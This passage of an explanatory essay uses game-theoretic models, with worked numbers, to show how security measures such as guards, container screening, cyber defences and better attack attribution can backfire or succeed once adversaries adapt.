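| 30 days | 0.054 |
| 100 days | 0.016 |

An operation of one or two days cannot lose, since the first day is always secret. An operation of 100 days loses if the daily chance of discovery is even 2%. If the adversary can discover the system on the first day and react at once, the break-even daily chance of discovery for a ten-day operation drops to about 13%. Ramiah and colleagues give a sum that allows for first-day discovery, but their shortened form of it does not, so the two give different answers.

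How quickly an adversary finds out about a security measure depends partly on the kind of measure. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an essay on secrecy in defence, notes that the first soldier to fall into a covered pit shows the rest of the army where it is, whereas a hidden camera can record many intruders without being discovered. Ramiah and colleagues assume a measure similar to the camera, because the adversary in their model does not learn during the operation whether his agents got through.

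If he did learn, he could work out that something had changed at port 1 without hearing of the system. Under the old detection rate, five agents in a row would fail there about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power), so five straight failures would give him good reason to suspect a change. With half of his agents going to port 1, this takes about ten days on average. He would notice sooner if the old detection rate had been lower. At a rate of one in ten, two agents in a row would fail 1% of the time.

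The defender might plan to remove the system as soon as she sees that he knows about it. Whether this helps depends on why he was using port 1. If the other ports were too far away, he goes back to port 1 and she has lost little. If he had never looked into the other ports, he now knows that they are easier, and she could go on losing 0.2 detections a day even after removing the system.

The model also keeps the detection rates at ports 2 and 3 fixed, which matters more the longer the operation lasts. Ramiah and colleagues suppose that the adversary varies his ports to stay unpredictable. This gives him a fourth reason to use port 1, since a defender who saw every agent arrive at port 2 would strengthen it. But she can also strengthen the other two ports when agents start to crowd into them. If that takes her a month, a loss of 0.2 detections a day comes to about six missed detections before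 she catches up.

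## Adversaries with different aims and defenders who act separately

The agent at port 1 could leave the defender worse off because the adversary had overlooked the easier ports or found them too far away. Even when the adversary knows every option and can reach all of them, a free measure can hurt the defender if he wants something other than her loss, if the measure strengthens him, or if several defenders choose separately.

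### An adversary with his own ranking

In a variant of the two-route example, the defender loses 130 instead of 80 from an attack on route B, and still loses 100 from an attack on route A. The adversary is now a smuggler who earns 50 on A and 40 on B, so he uses A. She gets a free guard who stops 80% of what he sends along A, which reduces her loss there to 20 and his earnings to 10. He moves to B, and she loses 130, compared with 100 without the guard. The direct effect is still −80, but the adaptation effect is now +110.

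In the proof that free protection cannot hurt, the right-hand inequality fails. Route B was always worse for the defender than route A, but the adversary had been avoiding it for his own reasons.

Write *g* for his gain and *L* for her loss on each route when neither has a guard. A free guard on A backfires if

*g* on A with the guard < *g* on B < *g* on A without it, and *L* on B > *L* on A.

If the guard costs *c*, the last part becomes *L* on B + *c* > *L* on A. If he learns of the guard with probability *k*, her expected loss with a free guard is 20(1 − *k*) + 130*k*, which exceeds 100 when *k* is above about 0.73.

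A security measure can backfire even if the adversary cares how much harm he does, because only his ranking of the route he leaves and the route he moves to matters. Bier warns that protecting one target could push terrorists towards attacks that are harder to carry out or bring them less publicity, but kill more people. Economists have looked for a similar effect in rescue at sea, where smugglers want paying passengers and rescuers want to prevent drownings.

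A stronger guard can be worse than a weak one against such an adversary. Suppose the guard stops a share *s* of the traffic on A. The smuggler earns 50(1 − *s*) there and stays as long as this is at least 40, which means *s* is at most 0.2. Her loss falls from 100 to 80 as *s* rises to 0.2, then jumps to 130 when *s* goes any higher. If she has the 80% guard, she should use him at a quarter of his strength.

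She is unlikely to know exactly what the smuggler would earn on B, so in Bier's model the defender has only probabilities for how much the attacker values each target. Suppose his earnings on B are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. He then stays on A with probability 1 − *s*, and her expected loss is 100(1 − *s*)² + 130*s*.

| Share of traffic on A that the free guard stops | Chance that the smuggler moves to B | Her expected loss |
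|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 90 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 87.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 108 |
| 1 | 1 | 130 |

The best guard stops 35% of the traffic, and any guard who stops more than 70% is worse than no guard. Bier also finds, more generally, that any asset, however important, can be protected too much relative to the others. A defender who cannot improve a weak site may do better to throw resources away than to spend them on a site that is already very secure.

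### An adversary who tries harder

The adversary can also stay with the same target and put more people, money or planning into the attack. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let him choose his effort after he has seen the defender's investment. In their example, an attack with effort *a* does damage with probability

P = *a* / [10(*a* + *S*)],

where *S* is the protection of the site, counting both what it already had and what the defender adds. Damage is worth *u* to him and each unit of effort costs him 1. He gets the most from the attack by choosing

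*a* = √(*uS*/10) − *S*,

or no effort at all if this is negative.

The attacker's effort *a* rises with the defender's protection *S* at first and later falls. One more unit of effort adds *S* / [10(*a* + *S*)²] to his chance of success. This return grows with *S* as long as *a* is larger than *S*, so he responds to extra protection by adding effort. Once *S* exceeds *a*, extra protection reduces the return and he cuts back. He gives up when *S* reaches *u*/10.

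The attacker's first reaction to added protection depends on how much he values damaging the site. If the site starts with a protection of 1, he never attacks when damage is worth 10 or less to him. If it is worth between 10 and 40, any added protection makes him try less hard. Above 40, a little added protection makes him try harder. The table shows the case where damage is worth 500 to him.

| Protection added | His effort | Chance of damage | Chance of damage if he had kept his effort at 6.1 |
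|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 10.4 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 1.1% |

In this example, more protection always lowers the chance of damage, so free protection never hurts the defender. But until she has added about 36 units, she will overestimate the benefit if she ignores the attacker's extra effort. If she has to pay for the protection, this mistake can leave her worse off than doing nothing. Suppose damage costs her 300 and each unit of protection costs 1. Adding 11.5 units would reduce her expected loss by 16 if the attacker kept his effort at 6.1. Because he increases it, her expected loss falls by only 10.8, which is less than the 11.5 she pays.

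Free protection would backfire if the adversary's extra effort added more damage than the protection removed. This never happens under Zhuang and Bier's success formula, but it can if effort comes in large steps. Suppose a target is worth 100 to the adversary. A casual attempt costs him nothing and succeeds 50% of the time, while a planned attack costs him 20 and succeeds 60% of the time. He makes the casual attempt because its expected payoff is 50, compared with 40 for the planned attack. A free guard then cuts the success rate of casual attempts to 10% but doesn't affect planned attacks. He switches to the planned attack, and the chance of damage rises from 50% to 60%.

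This is another case of differing aims, because he dislikes the effort and she gains nothing from it. The possible harm is also limited, because the chance of damage can rise by at most the cost of his extra effort divided by the target's value to him, which is 20/100 here. If it could rise by more, he would have planned the attack from the start.

In their survey *Games and Terrorism*, Sandler and Siqueira (2008) interpret the case of rising effort as an arms race that may leave both sides worse off. The formula above shows how. Suppose damage is worth 500 to the adversary and costs the defender 500, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. He then chooses an effort of 12.5, she raises the site's protection from 1 to 12.5, and the chance of damage is 5%. The chance would be the same if he cut his effort to 1 and she added nothing, and each would save 11.5. But if she adds nothing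 while he remains free to choose, he puts in 6.1 and the chance of damage rises to 8.6%. Doing nothing leaves her better off than the arms race only if she can count on him to hold back too.

### Measures that bring the adversary recruits

The proof also assumes that the measure makes no plan more damaging. Locks and guards usually meet this condition, but raids and arrests may not, because they can bring the adversary new supporters. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Rosendorff and Sandler, 2004) models a government that decides how hard to strike a terrorist group, which then chooses between an ordinary attack and a spectacular one. Striking weakens the group but also creates grievances that help it recruit, so a government that strikes too hard can leave the group strong enough for a spectacular attack. The government is most tempted to strike too hard when it expects large losses from terrorism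 and striking takes few resources.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has 100 members. A raid of size *x* removes 8*x* of them and angers *x*² other people into joining, so the group ends up with

100 − 8*x* + *x*² members.

A raid of size 4 reduces the group to 84. A raid of size 8 leaves it at 100, and a raid of size 10 increases it to 120. If a spectacular attack takes 110 members, only the largest raid makes it possible. This would be true even if the raid were free and the adversary wanted only to hurt the defender.

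In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in retaliation for the bombing of a Berlin discotheque that killed and injured American soldiers. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023), attacks on the interests of the United States and of Britain, whose bases the American aircraft had used, jumped over the next three months and returned to their earlier average in about a year. A return to the average does not offset the jump, so the raid added to the total unless attacks would have increased anyway. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report similar surges after Israeli raids on Palestinian groups.

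Dugan and Chenoweth's *Moving Beyond Deterrence* examined Israeli actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 and found that repressive actions were either unrelated to later terrorism or followed by more of it. The repression may not have caused the increases, because a government may act when it already expects more attacks.

Some groups may even want the government to strike. Carter (2012), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, finds that violent groups in Western Europe between 1950 and 2004 used guerrilla attacks to provoke forceful responses. A government that does not respond with force denies such a group what it wanted.

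### Defenders who push attacks onto each other

The proof also assumes a single defender who counts all the losses. In the original example, the loss is 100 on route A and 80 on route B, and the adversary is purely opposed to the defenders. If the routes lead to two towns that each look after only themselves, a free guard for town A cuts its loss from 100 to 0 but raises town B's from 0 to 80. The total falls by 20, consistent with the proof, but B is 80 worse off because of a measure it had no say in.

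Town A will pay up to 100 for a guard who is worth only 20 to the two towns combined. At any price between 20 and 100, A hires the guard, and the towns together end up worse off than if A had done nothing.

When one defender buys protection, its neighbour may buy it too, and both can end up worse off. Suppose a burglar will rob one of two shops, and each would lose 100 if robbed. An alarm costs 20 and reduces the damage by only 10, but the burglar prefers a shop without one. If neither shop has an alarm, each expects to lose 50. If only one has an alarm, it pays 20 and loses nothing more, while its neighbour loses 100. If both have alarms, each pays 20 and expects to lose another 45, for a total of 65. Each shop does better with an alarm whatever the other does, so both buy one. Together they lose 130, compared with 100 if neither had.

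Bier calls this a "security race" and finds that it can get much worse as the number of sites grows. With ten shops, nobody would buy the first alarm, since it costs 20 and removes an expected loss of only 10. But if all ten already have alarms, no owner would give his up, because he would lose 100 instead of 29. With all ten alarms in place, the shops lose 290 in total. In Bier's model, a single defender with a very large number of identical sites protects none of them, because an attack on any particular one is so unlikely. Separate owners, however, may keep paying to send the attacker elsewhere, and their total spending can grow without limit.

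Countries can act like the shops. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, find that governments tend to buy too much defence, which mostly benefits the country that pays for it, and do too little to weaken the terrorists, which benefits every country they threaten. Rosendorff and Sandler point out that a government may instead strike the terrorists too much if harsh strikes provoke spectacular attacks in other countries, because those countries then suffer part of the harm. Better intelligence does not necessarily help. Sandler and Siqueira describe an earlier model by Sandler and Lapan in which governments that learn which targets the terrorists prefer may compete even harder on defence.

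### When closing a road helps the attacker

When defenders act separately, the adversary can gain from losing an option. *Attack and interception in networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2023) models an attacker who chooses both a target and a path to it through a network. Each site chooses the probability *x* of intercepting him, at a cost of *x*²/2, and cares only about attacks on itself. The attacker and the sites all choose at the same time.

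In one example from Bloch and colleagues, a road runs from the attacker to town 1 and on to town 2, so he must get past the checks at town 1 to reach town 2. A successful attack is worth 0.25 to him at town 1 and 0.80 at town 2, and the attacked town loses the same amount. Bloch and colleagues then add a direct road to town 2. The figures in the table come from their equations. The attacker's payoff of 0.2456 that they print for the single road does not satisfy those equations.

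| | Single road through town 1 | With a direct road to town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interception at town 1 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Interception at town 2 | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Chance that he attacks town 1 | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| His expected payoff | 0.2428 | 0.2420 |
| Damage plus the towns' spending on checks | 0.480 | 0.486 |

The new road makes the attacker slightly worse off because the towns change their checks in response. If they kept their old checks, he could ignore the road and do as well as before. But he would use it, because the direct road would then give him 0.80 × (1 − 0.6875) = 0.25, which is better than 0.2428. Town 2 knows this and can no longer rely on town 1 to catch some of the attackers on their way, so it checks more. The attacker would do better if he could promise never to use the direct road, but the towns would have no reason to believe him.

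Bloch and colleagues compare this with Braess's paradox in traffic engineering, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer. An earlier version, *Attack and Interception in Networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2021), gives a general condition. A new direct road to a site hurts the attacker if it does not change which sites he might attack and the site is worth more than twice as much as the one he previously had to attack or pass just before reaching it. Here 0.80 is more than twice 0.25.

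Closing the direct road still benefits the towns, because they save about 0.007 on checks while damage rises by 0.0008. A national government that counted only the damage, and left each town to pay for its own checks, would wrongly conclude that the closure had backfired.

### Making defenders count each other's losses

Many economists reply that the harm from separate defenders is a reason to coordinate them. If town A had to compensate town B for the 80 of damage that its guard diverts there, the guard would be worth 100 − 80 = 20 to A, the same as he is worth to both towns together, and A would not hire him for more than that. A single owner of both shops would not buy the alarms either.

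Insurance can have a similar effect. Bier argues that uninsured owners may protect their buildings too much, because part of what they pay for is sending the attacker to someone else's. Bier offers this as an answer to the common objection that insurance gives owners less reason to protect their buildings. An insurer that covers many buildings bears more of the losses whichever building is attacked, so it has less reason to reward protection that only shifts the danger.

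Coordination also helps in the network. If one agency set the checks for both towns on the single road, each town would intercept 44% of the attackers who reach it. Damage and spending would total 0.444, compared with 0.480 when the towns choose separately. Bloch and colleagues report that under such an agency, adding a road from the attacker to any site on a line never leaves him worse off. Their own two-town example is an exception, since his payoff falls from 0.247 on the single road to 0.242 with the direct road. On the single road, checks in both towns protect town 2 more cheaply, and the agency accepts slightly more damage as a result. It still prefers the single road, which lowers its combined damage and spending by about 0.04.

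Coordination among defenders does not change what the adversary wants. The smuggler who earns more on the route where the defender loses 100 would still respond to a guard there by moving to the route where she loses 130, even if a single government were responsible for both. But a single government could at least foresee the move and post a weaker guard or none.

Sandler (2005), in *Collective versus unilateral responses to terrorism*, notes that defence in one country also deflects attacks to softer targets abroad, and that joint measures are particularly difficult when many nations have to agree. Separate agencies within one government may also behave like separate towns. Bier's example is an agency responsible for aviation, which may count only the attacks it prevents on aircraft and ignore those it diverts to other kinds of transport.

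## The view that adaptation is a reason to intervene

The adversary's reaction can also help the defender, because the adversary may give up. A measure that would waste money against a fixed adversary can therefore be worth buying against a reactive one. In the original two-route example, suppose the guard on route A costs 90 instead of 30. If the adversary keeps to A, the defender pays 90 and loses another 20, for a total of 110, compared with 100 for doing nothing. If he sees the guard and gives up, she loses only the 90.

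She needs to be fairly sure that he will give up, though. Let *g* be the probability that he does, and suppose that otherwise he moves to route B. Her expected loss is then 90 + 80(1 − *g*), which is below 100 only if *g* is more than 7/8. At the original price of 30, *g* only has to be more than 1/8.

Many scholars and officials think that terrorists never give up in this way. *Deterring Terrorism*, an article in *International Security*, traces this opinion to three beliefs: that terrorists are irrational, that they care about their political ends more than anything a state could threaten, and that nobody can find them. It argues that each belief is either false or implies something different from what people conclude. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) points out that even a group that uses suicide bombers wants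 its attacks to serve a cause, so its leaders may hold back if they expect an attack to fail.

### Screening containers for radioactive material

US Customs and Border Protection passes shipping containers through detectors that sound an alarm if they pick up radiation. Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, compare this with not screening, using estimates that come mostly from an earlier study by Bakir. The detectors cost $1.2 billion over ten years, in which 204 million containers enter the country, so screening costs about $6 a container. The chance that somebody tries to smuggle radioactive material in a container during those ten years is 10%, or about 5 in 10 billion for any one container. Material that gets through leads to an attack half the time. The attack they have in mind is a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that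 scatters radioactive material, and it would cost $40 billion. The expected damage per container is therefore

5/10,000,000,000 × 0.5 × $40 billion = $10.

The detectors sound an alarm for 80% of real threats, but also for 2.5% of harmless containers, because goods such as ceramic tiles are naturally radioactive. Among 10 billion containers, the alarm sounds for four of the five that hold a threat and for about 250 million others. Inspecting a container costs $600, including the delay, and finds a threat, if there is one, 90% of the time. Following up every alarm would cost 0.025 × $600 = $15 per container screened and prevent 0.8 × 0.9 × $10 = $7.20 of expected damage, so at these figures officers do better to ignore the alarms.

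Screening containers with detectors but without inspections stops nobody. Against a fixed adversary, it costs $6 a container and leaves the expected damage at $10, for a total of $16, compared with $10 for doing nothing.

A more selective detector could change this. If the alarm sounded for 1% of the containers with naturally radioactive goods instead of 80%, following up the alarms would cost about $0.19 per container instead of $15. Screening with inspections would then cost $8.99 in total, slightly less than doing nothing. Merrick and McLay conclude that such a detector would not affect the decision, but they undervalue inspections. Their calculation gives every container that passes inspection the same attack risk as an uninspected one, so inspections seem to prevent almost nothing.

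### How much deterrence screening needs

Smugglers may be less willing to use containers if they know about the detectors. Merrick and McLay express this with a factor *d*, the number of smuggling attempts without screening divided by the number with it. They apply the 10% chance of an attempt to the case with screening, so *d* = 2 means a 20% chance without it.

Write *L* for the expected damage per container with screening, which is $10. The defender loses $6 + *L* if she screens and *dL* if she does not. Screening is the better choice if

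*d* > 1 + 6/*L*,

which gives a threshold of 1.6. The detectors have to reduce the chance of an attempt over the ten years from at least 16% to 10%, which means putting off three in eight of the smugglers who would otherwise try.

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Expected damage per container (*L*) | Screening pays if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 1.6 |
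| An attack costs $100 billion | $25 | 1.24 |
| An attack costs $10 billion | $2.50 | 3.4 |
| All material that gets through leads to an attack | $20 | 1.3 |
| A tenth of it leads to an attack | $2 | 4 |
| Screening costs $15, from a later official estimate | $10 | 2.5 |

When an attack costs $100 billion, following up the alarms becomes worthwhile because it prevents $18 of damage per container for $15. This lowers the threshold further, from 1.24 to 1.12.

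Merrick and McLay doubt that anybody can estimate *d* itself. Intelligence experts would only need to judge whether it is above or below the threshold, which is much easier but can still be too hard, because the threshold depends on the cost of an attack. An expert who thinks that *d* is about 2 would recommend screening if an attack costs $40 billion but not if it costs $10 billion.

### Alarms that nobody follows up

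At the base figures, all of the detectors' benefit comes from the smuggler's reaction. If *d* is 2, the defender loses $20 a container by doing nothing. Screening costs $6, the direct effect is zero and the adaptation effect is −$10, so screening leaves her $4 better off. The detectors work as a bluff because the smuggler can see them but can't see what the officers do when an alarm sounds.

If the smuggler discovers the bluff, *d* drops to 1 and each container costs the defender $6 more than if she had done nothing. It would be hard to keep such a policy secret for ten years at every port in the country, especially when he can send a harmless load of tiles and see whether anyone opens the container.

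If the officers follow up every alarm, screening costs $6 + $15 + $2.80 = $23.80 and is worthwhile only if *d* is more than 2.38. Following up therefore needs more deterrence to justify it than bluffing does, but it is also likely to deter more, since the smuggler now faces a 72% chance of losing his material. Merrick and McLay recognise that following up alarms at random would deter some smugglers at a lower cost, but their method would need a separate guess at *d* for every possible inspection rate.

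Game theorists avoid this guess by modelling the smuggler's own choice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that getting a weapon through is worth 100 to him, acquiring and smuggling it costs him 10, and an inspection finds it 90% of the time. If the defender inspects a share *x* of all containers, his expected gain is

100(1 − 0.9*x*) − 10,

which falls to zero only when *x* is 1. The defender has to inspect every container to put him off. If he also expects her to retaliate in a way that costs him 60, whether or not the weapon gets through, inspecting a third of them is enough. If he thinks there is an even chance that she will carry out the threat, she has to inspect two thirds.

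*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* applies a model of this kind to public data and reaches a similar conclusion. Deterrence probably requires inspecting every container unless smugglers face a credible threat of severe retaliation, in which case partial inspection may be enough. Shan and Zhuang extend the model by letting the defender decide after the event whether to retaliate. She may not if retaliation is expensive, backing down does little harm to her reputation, or the public would not reward her for retaliating. A smuggler who expects this is harder to deter, so the defender has to inspect more.

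It can still be better to do nothing. In Merrick and McLay's example, the expected damage is $10 per container. At $600 per inspection, opening every container would cost 60 times the expected damage, and opening a third of them would cost 20 times the expected damage. A nuclear bomb would do far more damage than the dirty bomb in their example, which strengthens the case for inspection, but the defender would need to expect much more than $10 of damage per container to justify it.

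### Smugglers who take another route

In calculating their threshold, Merrick and McLay assume that a smuggler who avoids containers gives up, though they admit at the end of their paper that he is more likely to look for another method. They expect deterrence because, they argue, terrorists choose the route with the best chance of success, and they list air cargo, private boats and private aircraft among the alternatives. A smuggler who avoids containers for that reason is still a danger on another route.

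The following extension is not in Merrick and McLay's paper. Let *s* be the share of deterred smugglers who use another route and do as well there as they would have done with a container. Doing nothing costs 10*d* per container. Screening costs $6, plus $10 for the smugglers who still use containers, plus 10*s*(*d* − 1) for those who have moved. It is the better choice only if

(1 − *s*)(*d* − 1) × $10 > $6.

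| Attempts without screening, relative to attempts with it (*d*) | Screening pays if the share who move (*s*) is below |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.85 |

At *d* = 2, screening halves the number of attempts in containers, but it is worse than doing nothing if more than 40% of the deterred smugglers find another way in. If they all do, screening is worse than doing nothing at any value of *d*.

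The official again needs to judge only one quantity, (1 − *s*)(*d* − 1), which is the number of attempts that smugglers abandon for good for each one they still make in a container. It has to be more than 0.6. Analysts can't get this number from port records, so they have to estimate it from what happened after governments protected airports and embassies or policed smuggling routes.

Smugglers who switch routes but succeed less often count only in part. If all of them switch to boats, and the coastguard stops half of those who would have got through in a container, *s* is effectively 0.5. But if boats are a safer way in than containers and the smugglers had not thought of them before, *s* is more than 1, and even free detectors would do harm, as in the three-port model.

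### Five measures against a cyber attack

Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, study a state that fears a cyber attack on its power grid, ports or other essential services. The state can choose one of five measures or do nothing. The researchers used the literature and a panel of seven (junior) analysts to estimate what each measure costs, how likely an attack is after it, and how much damage the attack would do. They turned these estimates into probability distributions and drew 1,000 scenarios from them.

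They analysed the scenarios in two ways. In the first, the attacker strikes with an estimated probability that depends on the measure. In the second, he sees the measure and attacks only if the damage he expects to do is greater than his cost of attacking. The first four columns of figures below are rounded averages, in millions of dollars, calculated from their printed distributions. The last column gives the number of scenarios in which the measure was the defender's best choice in the second analysis.

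| Measure | Cost | Chance of attack | Damage if attacked | Expected loss | Best choice against a strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 630 | 315 | 0 |
| Sharing intelligence with allies | 150 | 50% | 205 | 250 | 712 |
| Making companies and the public more resilient | 300 | 33% | 220 | 375 | 99 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 250 | 45% | 370 | 420 | 79 |
| Banning hostile suppliers from the market | 400 | 20% | 120 | 425 | 110 |
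| Publicly threatening a response | 515 | 17% | 630 | 620 | 0 |

In the first analysis, Vonk and colleagues report that banning hostile suppliers is most often the best measure and that doing nothing is best only in very rare cases. On average, however, doing nothing is better than every measure except sharing intelligence, and about 110 better than a ban. Their printed optimisation formula adds a measure's cost to the defender's payoff, although they elsewhere define that payoff as what remains after the cost is subtracted. If their program also added the cost, that would explain why expensive measures came out well. This ranking is therefore a weak basis for choosing a measure.

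The second analysis is easier to reconcile with the averages. Suppose an attack costs the attacker 250. If the defender does nothing, he can do 630 of damage, so he attacks. If she shares intelligence, at a cost of 150, he can do only 205, so he does not attack. Compared with doing nothing, the direct effect reduces her losses by 425 and the adaptation effect reduces them by another 205, so after the cost of the measure she is 480 better off. A ban would also deter him, but it would cost her 400.

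No attack follows in 981 of the 1,000 scenarios. Doing nothing is never the best choice, so attacking an unprotected state is always worthwhile for the attacker. Public threats are never the best choice either, but this is weak evidence against them. In the second analysis, the attacker's payoff includes only the damage he does and the cost of his operation, so the prospect of punishment can't influence him.

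The success of intelligence sharing also depends on a change in what Vonk and colleagues assume the attacker knows. In the first analysis, he does not know about the sharing, so the chance of attack stays at 50%. In the second, he must know about it to be deterred. If he did not know, he would attack, and the defender would lose 150 + 205 = 355. That is still less than 630, so sharing would be worthwhile in this example even without deterrence.

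The attacker in the model can attack or refrain, but he cannot choose another target. If he could, sharing intelligence in the example would still be better than doing nothing as long as he did less than 480 of damage at the new target. Because sharing is cheap and greatly reduces the damage, it has a much larger margin than the container detectors do.

### When better attribution weakens deterrence

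A defender has to know who an attacker is to deter him by threatening punishment. This is often difficult with cyber attacks. In 1998, the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for break-ins to its computer networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that better evidence can weaken deterrence. In their model, the defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it, then decides whether to retaliate. She gains from punishing the attacker and loses from punishing somebody innocent.

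In one of their examples, the United States watches for attacks from North Korean servers. The warning appears in three quarters of the cases when North Korea attacks and in one quarter of the cases when it does not. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. If North Korea attacked rarely, a warning would probably be false and the United States would ignore it, so North Korea would attack more. If it attacked often, the United States would always retaliate, and North Korea would stop. The two sides settle where a warning is exactly 50% reliable. With *p* as the probability of an attack, this means

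0.75*p* / [0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)] = 0.5,

so *p* is 1/4.

Now suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. The ordinary warning, without the code, now appears in only half of the attacks. It is weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have contained the code. For the warning to be 50% reliable again, *p* has to rise to 1/3. Finding the code proves North Korea's guilt, but analysts find it too rarely for it to deter an attack by itself.

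The United States retaliates more accurately but suffers more attacks. In this example, the extra attacks outweigh the better accuracy whenever the harm from an attack exceeds the satisfaction of punishing it, as Baliga and colleagues assume throughout. Even a free discovery would therefore leave the United States worse off. The United States would do better if it could commit to responding as it did before, but once a warning appears without the code, it has no reason to respond that way.

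With several possible attackers, better detection of one can lead the others to attack more too. In another example, Iran retaliates if it is more than 75% sure who attacked, Israel attacks in 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 1/2. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. Evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is now too unreliable for Iran to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those Saudi attacks look Israeli, which makes evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the end, Iran never retaliates and both countries attack at every opportunity.

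Baliga and colleagues also identify improvements that never weaken deterrence, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose source is clear. In their model, missing an attack is better for deterrence than detecting it and blaming the wrong party. Adding a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence in the model, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender may be tempted to use it when she is unsure who attacked.

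Leaders who threaten publicly and then back down suffer politically at home. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and it makes leaders' threats more believable. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds that a defender can be worse off when she is able to bind herself more tightly by creating larger audience costs.

The harm from better attribution depends on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. If she improves her evidence without their knowledge, they attack as often as before and she retaliates more accurately, so she cannot end up worse off. Baliga and colleagues think it unrealistic that attackers would remain completely unaware, and expect the same effects if attackers have only a rough idea of what she can detect.

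## The view that visible or piecemeal protection is the mistake

In the two-route example, the defender has mostly chosen between doing nothing and posting one guard in full view on route A. Researchers who study *security games*, which are models of where to use scarce guards and patrols, would add more options. One guard could move between the routes unpredictably, or two guards could cover both. If either plan beats doing nothing, the defender's mistake was choosing a bad plan, and she should look for a better one before giving up on protection.

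### One guard in an unpredictable place

Suppose that the guard can also work on route B, where he reduces the loss from 80 to 20. Each day the defender draws lots and sends him to A with probability *x* and otherwise to B. The adversary knows *x* but not where the guard is that day. The expected damage is

on A: 100 − 80*x*

on B: 80 − 60(1 − *x*) = 20 + 60*x*

and the adversary takes the route where it is larger. A higher *x* protects A better and B worse, so the defender does best to make the two routes equally attractive:

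100 − 80*x* = 20 + 60*x*, which gives *x* = 4/7.

The expected damage is then 54.3 on either route, and the guard's cost of 30 brings her loss to 84.3.

| Plan | Cost of guards | Damage from the adversary's best reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One visible guard, always on A | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| One visible guard, always on B | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| One guard, on A four times in seven | 30 | 54.3 | 84.3 |
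| Two guards, one on each route | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The defender only has to hide where the guard is today. She can safely publish the odds of the guard being in each place, because the adversary can't use them to find a better route.

The best plan depends on the price of a guard. If she can hire only full-time guards, she should hire two when the price is below 34.3, one who moves at random when it is between 34.3 and 45.7, and none when it is higher. A guard who always stands on A in full view is never her best choice.

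If she can hire a guard by the day, the case for doing nothing is weaker still. Posting him on A on a random quarter of days works like the quarter-strength guard and reduces the damage to 80 for a quarter of the price. This plan beats doing nothing as long as a full-time guard costs less than 80. He would be worth the same 80 against a fixed adversary, so there is no reversal at any price.

### Why half the protection can be worse than none

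The first visible guard reduces the damage from 100 to 80, and the second reduces it to 20. Each guard costs 30, so buying only one gives a net loss of 10, while buying both gives a net gain of 20. An official who buys guards one at a time, and only if the next one is worth its price, will buy none.

The same thing happens with the smuggler who can choose between trips of 4, 5 and 9 days. A day's delay is still worth 10 to the defender, and a roadblock now costs 20.

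| Trips with a roadblock | Trip he takes | Value of the delay | Cost | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 0 | 0 | |
| 5-day trip only | 4 days | 0 | 20 | 20 worse |
| 4-day trip only | 5 days | 10 | 20 | 10 worse |
| Both | 9 days | 50 | 40 | 10 better |

A roadblock on the 5-day trip adds no delay unless the 4-day trip is also blocked, in which case it adds four days. A single roadblock is worth buying only if it costs less than 10, but a pair is worth buying if each costs less than 25.

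Mathematicians call such growing returns *supermodular* and shrinking returns *submodular*. Comparing two sums shows which applies to two roadblocks. The first sum adds the length of his best trip with both in place to its length with neither, which here is 9 + 4 = 13. The second adds its lengths with each roadblock alone, which here is 5 + 4 = 9. The first sum is larger, so the returns grow. If both roadblocks stood on the 4-day trip, one behind the other, the sums would be 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 + 5 = 10. The returns would then shrink, and the second roadblock would add nothing. *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (Zhou, Jiang and Shen, 2026) works out when each pattern holds in networks of any shape. Its conditions depend only on where the possible blocks are, and a planner can check them without trying every combination.

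*Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) proves that if an evader does not react to checkpoints, each extra one adds less to the chance of catching him. If no single checkpoint is worth its price against such an evader, no group of them is either. A planner who applied this rule to a smuggler who does react would try one roadblock, see that it wasn't worth the money, and wrongly conclude that two wouldn't be either.

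### Committing to a random plan

A defender who chooses at random still has to decide whether to tell the adversary her odds. In game theory, she *commits* to a plan if she announces it and cannot go back on it. Against a purely opposed adversary, it makes no difference whether she commits to her odds or both sides choose at the same time. The expected damage on the two routes is 54.3 either way.

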